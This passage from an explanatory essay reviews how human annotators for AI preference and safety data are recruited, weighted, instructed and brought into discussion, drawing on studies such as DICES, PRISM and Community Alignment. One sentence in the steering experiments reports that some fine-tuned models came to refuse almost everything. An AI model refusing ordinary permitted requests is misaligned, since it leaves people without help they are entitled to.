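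A broad pool of raters can be less likely than experts to flag harm. Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the 350 conversations, mostly because the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels reflect company policy as well as their own perception of harm. Still, the disagreement is a problem for agreement-based screening, because a rater who always sided with the majority would have matched the experts only 66% of the time and missed a 75% cutoff.

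*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the erratic scores for "Hello", covers many more people and lets them choose the topic. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, recruited through the platform Prolific and paid £9 an hour. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots and scored the replies. The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models, all now old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 7B.

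The team drew samples of about 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere it ran 33 national studies with quotas, because an open call would have drawn mostly Europeans and North Americans. The final sample still skewed White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

Kirk and colleagues used the data to test how well a model chosen by one group suits everyone else. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample and took the model each group scored highest on average. Smaller groups more often picked a model that served the population badly. Groups of men chose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 White people chose models that did slightly better on the population's average but worse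 for people who were not White, which the average alone would not show.

The ranking of models also shifted with the sample. Llama 7B fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. These models have since been replaced, but the problem of letting one group choose for another does not depend on which models are compared. In the American sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, so even a perfectly representative panel would have left most people preferring a different model.

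### How much demographics predict

DICES and PRISM both use demographic categories to organise recruitment, but a person's category only weakly predicts how they will label a given text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied three datasets, including DICES, in which several people judged the same texts. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for a text, or more than 1.7% in DICES. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) similarly found that personal characteristics explained under 10% of the variance in many language tasks.

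These percentages are easy to misread, because even a large difference between groups explains little about individuals. Consider the lynching exchange again, with two groups of equal size. The share of variance that group membership explains is

$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2/4}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}=\frac{(0.70-0.36)^2/4}{0.53\times0.47}\approx 0.12$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares in each group who said "unsafe" and $\bar p$ is their average. A gap of 34 points, wide enough to reverse most panels' verdicts, accounts for only 12% of the variance. On a text that divides people evenly, 6.2% would correspond to a gap of about 25 points and 1.7% to a gap of about 13. Low predictive power is therefore no reason to ignore who is in the pool.

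A fact about a group's average need not hold for its members, which is a reason not to treat any one person as representative of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from the usual name for this mistake. Nearly a third of the Black raters did not call the lynching exchange unsafe, and over a third of the White raters did.

Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked language models to predict labels. Nine models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted individual labels about equally well with and without the annotator's demographic profile. Balanced accuracy was 0.587 without the profile and 0.588 when the models had it and reasoned about it. But the error in predicting the average label across all annotators fell by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Individual differences that demographics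 can't explain largely cancel out when many people's labels are averaged, so a small shared tendency becomes easier to see.

How much an annotator's background affects their ratings also depends on the text. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed two datasets of offensive and hateful comments in full, allowing for differences in how strict the annotators were and how bad the comments were. No demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect by itself in either dataset. In one of them, however, the presence of hateful words changed older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own group, for example when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic posts. An average over thousands of comments can easily hide a large difference on a few dozen.

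The trait most obviously related to a task isn't always the one that matters most. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that men and women labelled potentially sexist tweets similarly, but the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. A team that had balanced its pool by gender alone would have missed this larger divide. Differences between the tweets, however, accounted for 92% of the variance in labels.

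A balanced pool of annotators may also lack the knowledge the task needs, because belonging to a group is not the same as having a standpoint. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that a team that confuses the two may become falsely confident that it has included the right people.

### Oversampling a small group

A sample that mirrors the population will contain too few members of a small group to show what they think. The usual remedy is to recruit more of them than their share of the population and then weight the ratings to correct for it. Suppose a team recruits 250 of its 500 raters from a group that makes up 10% of the population. To restore the population's proportions, the team gives each rater from the group a weight of $0.10/0.50=0.2$ and every other rater a weight of $0.90/0.50=1.8$.

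Uneven weights make the overall estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on half of the raters. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{500^2}{250(0.2)^2+250(1.8)^2}=\frac{250{,}000}{820}\approx 305$$

The team pays for 500 people but estimates the whole population's view only as precisely as a sample of about 305 would. On a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error grows from about 4.4 to 5.6 points. But the estimate for the small group rests on 250 people instead of the 50 that proportional sampling would have supplied, which cuts its margin of error from about 14 points to 6. This is a good trade if the team needs to know whether the group sees something others miss.

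Weighting also raises the question of whose views a label should reflect, which statistics can't answer. If 70% of the small group and 36% of everyone else called a reply unsafe, as with the lynching exchange, the share of "unsafe" ratings among the 500 raters would be 53% without weights and 39% with them. Weighting would therefore reverse the majority label. The weighted figure estimates what people overall would say, but a company that wants to know whether a reply will alarm the people it concerns should look at the 70%. If it publishes only the weighted majority label, it leaves out the information it recruited 200 extra members of the group to collect.

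### Choosing between quotas, oversampling and partnerships

Quotas work well for finding out what a population thinks. They are fairly easy to run on a platform that holds demographic records, and anyone can check whether a team has filled them. They do little for small groups, since a proportional sample of 500 includes only about five people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Some employers may also face the legal obstacle that OpenAI described.

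Oversampling provides enough people to compare groups and see disagreement within each one. It somewhat reduces overall precision, and the team must decide in advance which groups to oversample. Like a quota, it selects people by group membership rather than by what they know.

Partnerships with community organisations instead choose annotators for their knowledge. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people react to the "cancelling" of celebrities, took a related approach. It recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers who were interested in the subject, rather than hiring crowd workers. The annotators produced 11,935 annotations of 2,094 YouTube comments, and could decline to label a comment. They were demographically unbalanced as a group, so their average judgement is a poor measure of public opinion, but the study did not set out to measure that.

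A partnership takes longer than posting a task on a platform, and Fleisig and colleagues observe that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly. They add that such work can unfairly burden a minority group if the resulting system doesn't serve that group any better, and that detailed records about a small community put its members' privacy at risk. Paying partners properly and letting them control what happens to the data would address some of these problems.

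The methods can also work together. In the slur example, the company could use oversampling to learn how many Aboriginal Australians find the post hateful and how much they disagree. An Aboriginal organisation could explain how people use the word and name other slurs that the company had not thought to show its annotators.

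## What annotators are shown and how they may answer

Annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown, so a team can recruit the right people and still learn little from them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. A developer who wants to serve both groups samples a few replies from a model and asks people from each group to pick the best. If every reply is secular, the religious annotators can only pick the one they mind least, and recruiting more of them would just add more votes for secular replies.

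### Comparing people's choices with models' replies

To find out how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, put together 60 everyday prompts, such as asking for travel tips or a wedding toast. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts with four replies apiece and picked a favourite. One reply was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the other three, the researchers chose two that leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension and one that was balanced.

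About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of these scores.

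The researchers then had 21 models, all now old, answer each prompt 20 times. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced reply each answer fell on. In a test on replies the researchers had labelled, its judgements matched their labels 80 to 84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88 to 91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language.

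People's scores spread widely in all directions within every country, and the five countries looked much alike, so recruiting one typical person from each would not have captured this variety. But nearly all of the models' English replies scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

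Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English replies align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored, on each of the two dimensions, at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. It does not show how many people would be content with the models' answers.

The figure also rests on very few choices per person. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so roughly three usable choices remained for each dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided. Suppose people picked at random among the other three replies, and the lowest model score was 0.5 on both dimensions. The chance of averaging at least 0.5 over three picks is 17/27, so the share of people in the corner would be

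$$\left(\tfrac{17}{27}\right)^2\approx 0.40$$

People with no settled values could therefore have produced a figure close to 41%. Repeating some prompts would have shown how much of the spread was real.

People chose the ordinary reply more often than the 25% expected from random picking. It received 53% of choices in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Many people evidently like what models already say, but the ordinary reply also had an advantage because it was usually secular or self-expressive, so people who wanted that kind of answer had two to choose from.

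### What four sampled replies leave out

The replies themselves are better evidence. Developers of preference datasets usually show an annotator at most four independently sampled replies. Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional reply and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Zhang and colleagues put the share of sets without such a reply at 60 to 80%, although their average for traditional values implies 85%.

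A little arithmetic shows why drawing more replies is a poor remedy. If each reply has a probability $p$ of being traditional, a set of $n$ independent replies contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If four replies give 15% coverage, $p$ is about 4%. A developer would then need at least 23 replies per prompt to reach 60% coverage, far more than an annotator could sensibly compare.

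Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, did not reliably help either. A model can vary its wording without varying its perspective, for example by telling a mourner in many different ways that time heals but never mentioning faith.

Adding models helps only if their biases differ. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared responses from 23 models with responses from people. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that earlier work on sameness lacked this human baseline. In 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' responses resembled each other more than two people's responses did. This result makes it less surprising that using 21 models left the same gaps as using one, although similar text need not express similar values.

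### Negatively correlated sampling

In ordinary sampling, a developer sends the same prompt to a model four times, and the model writes each reply without access to the others. Zhang and colleagues instead send the prompt once, with an instruction to write four responses that represent diverse values. The model writes them in sequence, so each reply depends on the ones before it. After a secular reply, for example, another secular reply is less likely because it would not satisfy the instruction, which is why the method is called negatively correlated sampling. A program then splits the text into four options for the annotator.

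For example, GPT-4o answered a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat. When the replies were sampled independently, all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what the user was putting off. With the new instruction, one reply suggested working for just five minutes, while another said that life isn't all about productivity.

Across the survey prompts, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30% to 53%. The instruction mentioned neither kind of value, so the models must already have been able to express these views. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt reliably made models' metaphors more varied.

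The method cannot supply a view that the model is unable to generate. A model trained without examples of the Australian slur could write four replies that express very different values but all treat the post as harmless. Developers can avoid this by using people's own words. *CommunityBench* (2026) built its option sets from Reddit comments, choosing ones that differed in meaning, emotional tone and popularity. The range of views in these sets still depends on who writes on Reddit.

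### What models learned from each set

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied candidate responses lead to different models. For the opening prompts in PRISM, they prepared three sets of responses: independent replies from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated replies from Llama-3.3-70B. In each set, a GPT-4o judge picked the reply that best expressed a given value.

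They then used these choices to steer two Llama models in four ways. Prompt steering put ten of the preferred replies into the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred replies. The other methods were DPO, explained earlier, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several replies to a prompt against one another. The table gives the results for the larger, 70-billion-parameter model. Each figure shows how often the steered model beat the original at expressing the value, so 50% means no change.

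| Value and method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional: fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Traditional: DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional: GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival: prompt steering | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival: fine-tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
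| Survival: DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival: GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

The DPO formula helps explain the pattern because it compares the preferred reply with the rejected one. If both replies are secular, they may differ only in wording, in which case the model learns which wording to prefer.

Gains were smaller for secular-rational values, where the trained models won 55 to 70% of comparisons. In one exception to the general pattern, prompt steering towards survival values worked better for the smaller Llama with PRISM's original replies. The GRPO comparison needs some caution because the researchers had to use a stronger KL penalty with some of the independent sets to stop models from refusing almost everything. In the survival runs for the larger model, $\beta$ was 0.4 with independent replies and 0.05 with negatively correlated ones. The DPO runs in the table are the fairer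 comparison because they all used the same $\beta$.

The same judge chose the preferred replies and scored the trained models. Its errors therefore matter less to whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, but the experiment does not show that people would see the results as traditional. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, the judge scored 85.8% for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival dimension.

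Two broad dimensions also cover only part of what people disagree about. This limitation hardly affects the negative result, since a method that misses even broad dimensions probably misses subtler ones too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens the positive result, because negatively correlated sampling improved coverage of these values but its effect on others is less certain.

### The Community Alignment dataset

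The same team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated replies and one ordinary reply. In later turns, all four replies were negatively correlated.

At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt, which they cannot do with PRISM. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. In the attention tests, only one of the four replies was related to the prompt, so someone with unusual values could pass as easily as anyone else.

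*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found little sign in the English part of the data that a wide choice of values leads people to reward whichever reply flatters them. The chosen reply was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%.

The dataset has its own gaps. All annotators needed some English, and most had a university education. The developers used a model to write the prompts that many people answered, and told it to avoid politics, hate speech, human rights, and mental or emotional health. That instruction would probably have excluded the message about grief. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own conversations, but then nobody else judged the same replies.

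### Personal opinions and shared rules

The instructions determine whose judgment a label records. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which ask annotators for their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, which ask them to apply a stated rule. In its experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 tweets. On average, two members of the same group agreed 73.9% of the time when asked whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, 93.7% when given detailed rules, and 72.5% when given only a short definition of hate speech.

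Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. The high figure shows that people can apply the same rule, not that they came to share an opinion. Agreement was low with the short definition, seemingly because those annotators fell back on their own views, so developers could wrongly assume that such labels follow a common standard.

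Detailed rules can protect a minority's knowledge as well as exclude it. Four Americans who have never heard the Australian slur can still label the post correctly if the rules list it. If the rules omit it, the Australian annotator may have to label the post against her own judgment. Röttger and colleagues warn that a rule-writing process without marginalised people may disregard their beliefs. Outsiders can at least read and dispute rules that are written down.

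Looser instructions leave more room for dissent, but they also create disagreements about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Two people might choose different replies to the mourner even if they agree about which is kinder and which is more practical. Asking them again won't reveal this difference if each interprets the question the same way every time.

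This kind of ambiguity is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements in the preference data they studied to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many projects deliberately leave the criteria open, especially for expert annotators, and expect the reward model to infer them. But even experts sometimes judge citations by rules of thumb.

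Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving annotators concrete examples and having them rate qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. That would remove much of the ambiguity, but the choice of qualities can also favour one view. For example, a response that offers a prayer would score poorly if annotators were asked to rate practical advice. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label, so that a team can tell whether two people applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

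A question can also be precise and allow different answers. "Which reply would comfort you more?" is clearer than "Which reply is more helpful?", and religious and secular annotators can still answer it differently.

### Forced choices, ties and rating scales

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) observed that annotation guidelines have often told people to pick a winner even when they see none. People use other options when they have them. Visitors to *RSI Arena* (2026), a site for comparing two anonymous models, cast 1,291 valid votes, of which 22% were either ties (159) or "both are bad" (129). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% between closely matched models on Chatbot Arena, a similar site.

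*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model mismeasures the strength of preferences if annotators who see no difference must pick at random. Suppose 40 out of 100 annotators like two replies equally, 54 prefer A and 6 prefer B. A forced choice gives A about 74 votes, while dropping the ties gives it 90% of the remaining votes. Both methods lose the information that 40 annotators had no preference. Under the standard reward formula, the gap between the replies' rewards is $\ln(74/26)\approx1.05$ with a forced choice and $\ln(54/6)\approx2.20$ with the ties dropped.

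A "neither" button matters even more when the candidate replies cover a narrow range of views. It lets the religious mourner reject two secular replies, but it does not record what she wanted instead. In a small pilot for their survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues let people describe a reply of their own when none of the options suited them. An "unsure" button distinguishes annotators who cannot judge two replies from those who think the replies are equally good.

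Choices between replies also leave out how strongly people prefer one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can systematically find the model people like best from such choices alone. For instance, an updated assistant might word two replies slightly better but say something hurtful to a grieving user in a third. It would win two of the three comparisons, though most users might reasonably prefer the old version.

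Ratings can capture the size of the harm, but two people who think it equally serious may score it differently, one at 70 and the other at 50. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) discusses this weakness. The format can also influence which system appears better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), when people ranked the answers, a system built from rankings led its base model by 11.2% and a system built from ratings led by 5.3%. When people rated the answers instead, the system built from ratings was slightly ahead, by 5% to 4%. Later work by Dalia Ali and colleagues, cited in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that the choice of rating scale can also change how a trained model behaves.

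### When several answers are acceptable

Chua and colleagues studied what happens when people can approve more than one answer. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Many people could accept either date, depending on which event they had in mind, but a format that selects a single winner keeps only one of the dates.

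The researchers gave 20 Malaysians prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt came with one reply from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one from GPT-5-Nano and one from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview. Three people judged each reply as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. In 70% of cases, a person accepted more than one reply to the same prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by two or more of the three judges, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a reply with majority support.

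The written reasons suggest that some of the discarded replies had merit. The winning reply to a question about whether a private company should use Malay gave practical corporate advice. Another reply, which would have been discarded, explained the tension between national identity and business custom, and two of the three judges accepted it.

The 79% figure follows almost entirely from how readily people accepted replies, so it does not show that particular groups agreed on particular alternatives. People accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If each judgement were independent and had that probability of acceptance, a reply would win a majority about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have at least two such replies. Chua and colleagues found that people who accepted more replies were no less likely to agree with the majority, but with three judges per prompt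 this is a weak check. They also say that 20 participants cannot represent Malaysia.

The study is still useful because a forced choice would have hidden the high rate of acceptance. Suppose that in each of two communities, 60 people prefer the secular reply to the mourner and 40 prefer the spiritual one. In the first, everyone finds both replies acceptable, while in the second, each group finds the reply the other prefers hurtful. A forced choice would give the same 60 to 40 result in both, but an assistant that always gave the secular reply would do little harm in the first community and hurt 40 people in the second.

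Asking only which replies are acceptable, however, does not show which one people prefer. A developer can have annotators mark every acceptable reply and then name their favourite. This takes a little longer, but richer answers can also help training. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) found that models generally did better when they learned from the top two choices instead of only the first.

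## Discussion and written reasons among annotators

Most annotators work alone, even when the answer form is well designed. Fazelpour and Fleisher use the example of the evaluator who spots a privacy risk to show what information is lost as a result. Suppose a model's reply gives a patient's age, postcode and date of admission, but no name. Four evaluators mark the reply safe. The fifth marks it unsafe because she knows of a public register that would let an attacker identify the patient. Her colleagues never hear about the register and will miss the same risk next time. The company sees only one vote against four and may take it for a mistake.

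Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that more diverse recruitment or a better voting rule can't fully solve this problem, because what one annotator knows still doesn't reach her colleagues. They suggest asking annotators for reasons as well as labels, and planning who sees whose answers. Either change could spread her knowledge, but she could also give in after contact with four people who disagree.

### How annotators can exchange reasons

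The simplest procedure is to have each annotator write a sentence explaining their label. The evaluator would name the register, and the company could check what it contains. Other annotators don't need to see her reason, so they put no pressure on her, but they don't learn from it either.

A team can also show each annotator someone else's reason for the opposite answer, then ask whether they want to change their answer. The two people don't have to be online at the same time, but the reader can't ask the writer questions.

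In a live discussion, each annotator first answers alone, then exchanges messages with people who disagree, and then answers again.

Teams can limit who sees whose answers by putting people in pairs or small separate groups. The Delphi method, which organisations use for expert forecasts, restricts contact even more. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes how experts answer anonymously and a facilitator sends them a summary of the estimates and reasons before the next round. The facilitator also removes reasons that seem irrelevant, so a facilitator who didn't see why the register mattered could leave out a reason based on it.

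### Written reasons

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested written reasons with workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The rules were harder than they sound because holding national office counted as living in the country, but working in a city did not count as living there. After answering, workers justified their choice, read an argument for the opposite one and decided whether to switch.

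The 116 workers who did all three steps were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for the 51 workers who only answered. More than half of this gain came before they read anyone else's argument, when 66% of their answers were already correct. Having to explain an answer seems to make people more careful, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that different kinds of people stayed for the longer task.

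Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers, but the changes prompted by the researchers' arguments were no more likely to be correct. In an early prototype, bad arguments drew almost as many workers away from correct answers as good arguments drew towards them.

Drapeau and colleagues responded by keeping only workers whose reasons usually scored above the median on a readability formula, which gives higher grades to longer words and sentences. With this filter and a statistical method for combining answers, the full procedure reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote of isolated workers at the same cost. The procedure also raised workers' median time for 20 sentences from 15 minutes to 25.

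The 84% warrants caution for two reasons. The correct answer to all 20 test sentences was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised their accuracy. The filter could also exclude someone who knows about the register but explains it in short, plain sentences, which would add a new source of perspectival homogenisation.

### Live discussion

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), a later system from some of the same researchers, pairs workers who disagree and lets them argue by chat. The researchers compared it with MicroTalk's single opposing argument on 23 sentences of the same kind. Discussion raised the average accuracy of 38 workers by 16.7 percentage points, while the single argument raised that of 12 workers by 6.8.

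They also tried a word puzzle. Given the words "business", "card" and "knot", for example, a worker had to find the one related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because a business can be a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. The accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion, though no comparison group reconsidered the puzzles without talking.

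When Chen and colleagues read the transcripts, they attributed 79% of the changed answers on the sentence task to a partner's argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. But each discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average and paid 50 cents, compared with 14 seconds and 5 cents for reading an argument and reconsidering. Chen and colleagues recommend discussion only for difficult items where accuracy matters a great deal, such as those in test sets.

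Cicero's pairing rule can also give a lone dissenter more discussions than anyone else. Unless the requester stops it early, the system keeps pairing people who disagree and haven't yet discussed the item with each other. If nobody changed their mind, the evaluator would have four discussions and each of her colleagues only one. She would have more chances to explain about the register, but she would also have to argue more than any of them.

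Both systems aim for one correct answer. Schaekermann and colleagues also wanted to know which disagreements discussion cannot settle. They recruited 316 workers for the discussion condition, who either did the sentence task or labelled product reviews as sarcastic or not. Workers first labelled items alone, then joined groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of chat, each worker privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

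On the sentence task, the answers of workers who had discussed the items scored higher than workers' original answers. Scores did not detectably improve when workers reconsidered alone or saw how others had voted without discussing it, although only 24 and 26 workers, respectively, took part in these comparisons. The scores excluded "irresolvable" answers, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The logistics were also difficult because workers had to return at set times over four hours, and the researchers excluded 110 of 418 groups after people dropped out.

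Groups were much less likely to agree when their members called a case subjective. In the fitted model, the odds of agreement when every member said this were about a ninth of the odds when none did. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Disputes about sarcasm were no harder to settle overall than disputes about the sentences, so agreement is weak evidence that a question had one right answer.

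Discussion is most clearly useful when one person has noticed something others missed. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from no contradiction to contradiction. A majority vote among several experts could have missed contradictions that only one expert had seen.

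### Discussion with a language model

Finding another person to talk to is slow and costly, so *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the discussion partner. The model asked annotators Socratic questions about their reasoning. Accuracy rose on the sentence task, and participants liked the experience. An annotator can use such a partner at any time and doesn't face a majority, but she may not learn about the register if the model has no information about it.

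A model's questions can also shift people's opinions. In two experiments with 5,000 participants, *Beyond argumentation* found that Socratic dialogue with an AI moderated extreme positions on a gun policy more than reflective writing did. Some participants may have found real weaknesses in their arguments. But if annotators talk to the model before recording an answer, the team can't tell how much the conversation changed their views.

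Simulating the whole discussion works less well. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two GPT-4o agents debated 336 disputed utterances for up to ten rounds each, starting from the labels two experts had given. The agents reached the experts' eventual decision only about half the time. Newer models may do better, and the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) limits its negative finding to weaker models.

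### Conformity and lost independence

The main argument for keeping annotators apart is that independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of labelling a factual item correctly. If they work independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the group is right only 70% of the time, even though its unanimous answer looks more reliable than a split vote.

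In experiments, people move their numerical estimates towards one another's. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland and had them answer each question several times. When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not improve.

Discussion can produce better results than seeing other people's numerical answers. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes the human evidence on social influence as mixed, which seems fair.

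A small example shows why the results vary. Suppose the true value is 100, four people guess 60 and one guesses 100, so the average is 68. Everyone sees the others' guesses and moves halfway towards the average of those guesses. The four rise to 65 and the fifth falls to 80, so the group's average is still 68. The guesses are closer together, but their average is no more accurate. If the fifth person stays at 100, the average rises to 72. Discussion therefore helps when better-informed people change their minds less than others, and reasons can give them grounds to hold firm.

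The result also depends on who sees whose answers. If everyone else in the example sees only the answer of one person who guessed 60, and that person sees everyone's, the average falls to 65. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found in experiments that group estimates became more accurate when each person saw the answers of the same small number of others, but that networks built around one central person were more prone to error.

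Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that mixing people from different backgrounds should ease the pressure to conform. However, in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) ran randomised experiments with crowd workers and found no conclusive evidence that partners with different perspectives reduced bias more than partners with similar ones. Whether interaction reduced bias depended on the task.

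### Protecting dissent during discussion

Recording private answers first captures each person's view before anyone else can influence it. If an evaluator later gives in, the company can see that she objected and ask why she changed her mind. MicroTalk, Cicero, and Schaekermann and colleagues all used this precaution on labelling tasks, but none compared it with open discussion from the start, so its effect on the final labels is unknown.

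Schaekermann and colleagues took further steps against conformity. Workers used pseudonyms and could not see one another's revised answers until everyone had submitted theirs. People with few disagreements to discuss received other items to label, so nobody could save work by guessing the popular answer at the start. One incentive probably encouraged conformity, because workers earned an extra 50 cents per case only if the whole group gave the expert's answer.

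In groups that began split two to one, the original majority prevailed about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their method discourages groupthink, the tendency to suppress dissent and go along with the group. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the result doesn't show that dissenters persuaded majorities as often as the reverse.

Teams can also preserve dissent after the discussion by storing each person's final answer and reason instead of one agreed label. Schaekermann and colleagues summarise research on juries, which found that requiring unanimity led to more conflict, more changes of position and greater confidence in the verdict. A labelling team that demands consensus might likewise produce labels that look more certain than the evidence warrants. The "irresolvable" option removes that demand, but the study did not compare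 it with compulsory agreement.

Sparse networks have the least support from labelling experiments. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend them on the basis of network research, and a minority might benefit from time to develop its reasons before everyone hears the majority's view. The pairs in Cicero and the groups of three in Schaekermann's study limited contact, but neither study compared different networks. The experiments on numerical estimates may not apply to hate speech or comforting replies, where annotators can differ in their values and there may be no correct answer.

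A reasonable compromise is to collect private answers, ask for written reasons where they differ, and arrange a discussion only if the reasons leave something that discussion could settle. The evaluator's sentence about the register might be enough for everyone. Two people who want different kinds of comfort after a death may understand each other fully and still disagree, so a team has little reason to pay them to keep talking.

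### Reflexive annotating

Annotators can also explain how their own background affects a judgment. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) call this reflexive annotating. They tested it with 30 workers from Prolific, aged 19 to 67, and interviewed five of them afterwards. Seventeen workers described themselves as White and ten as Black.

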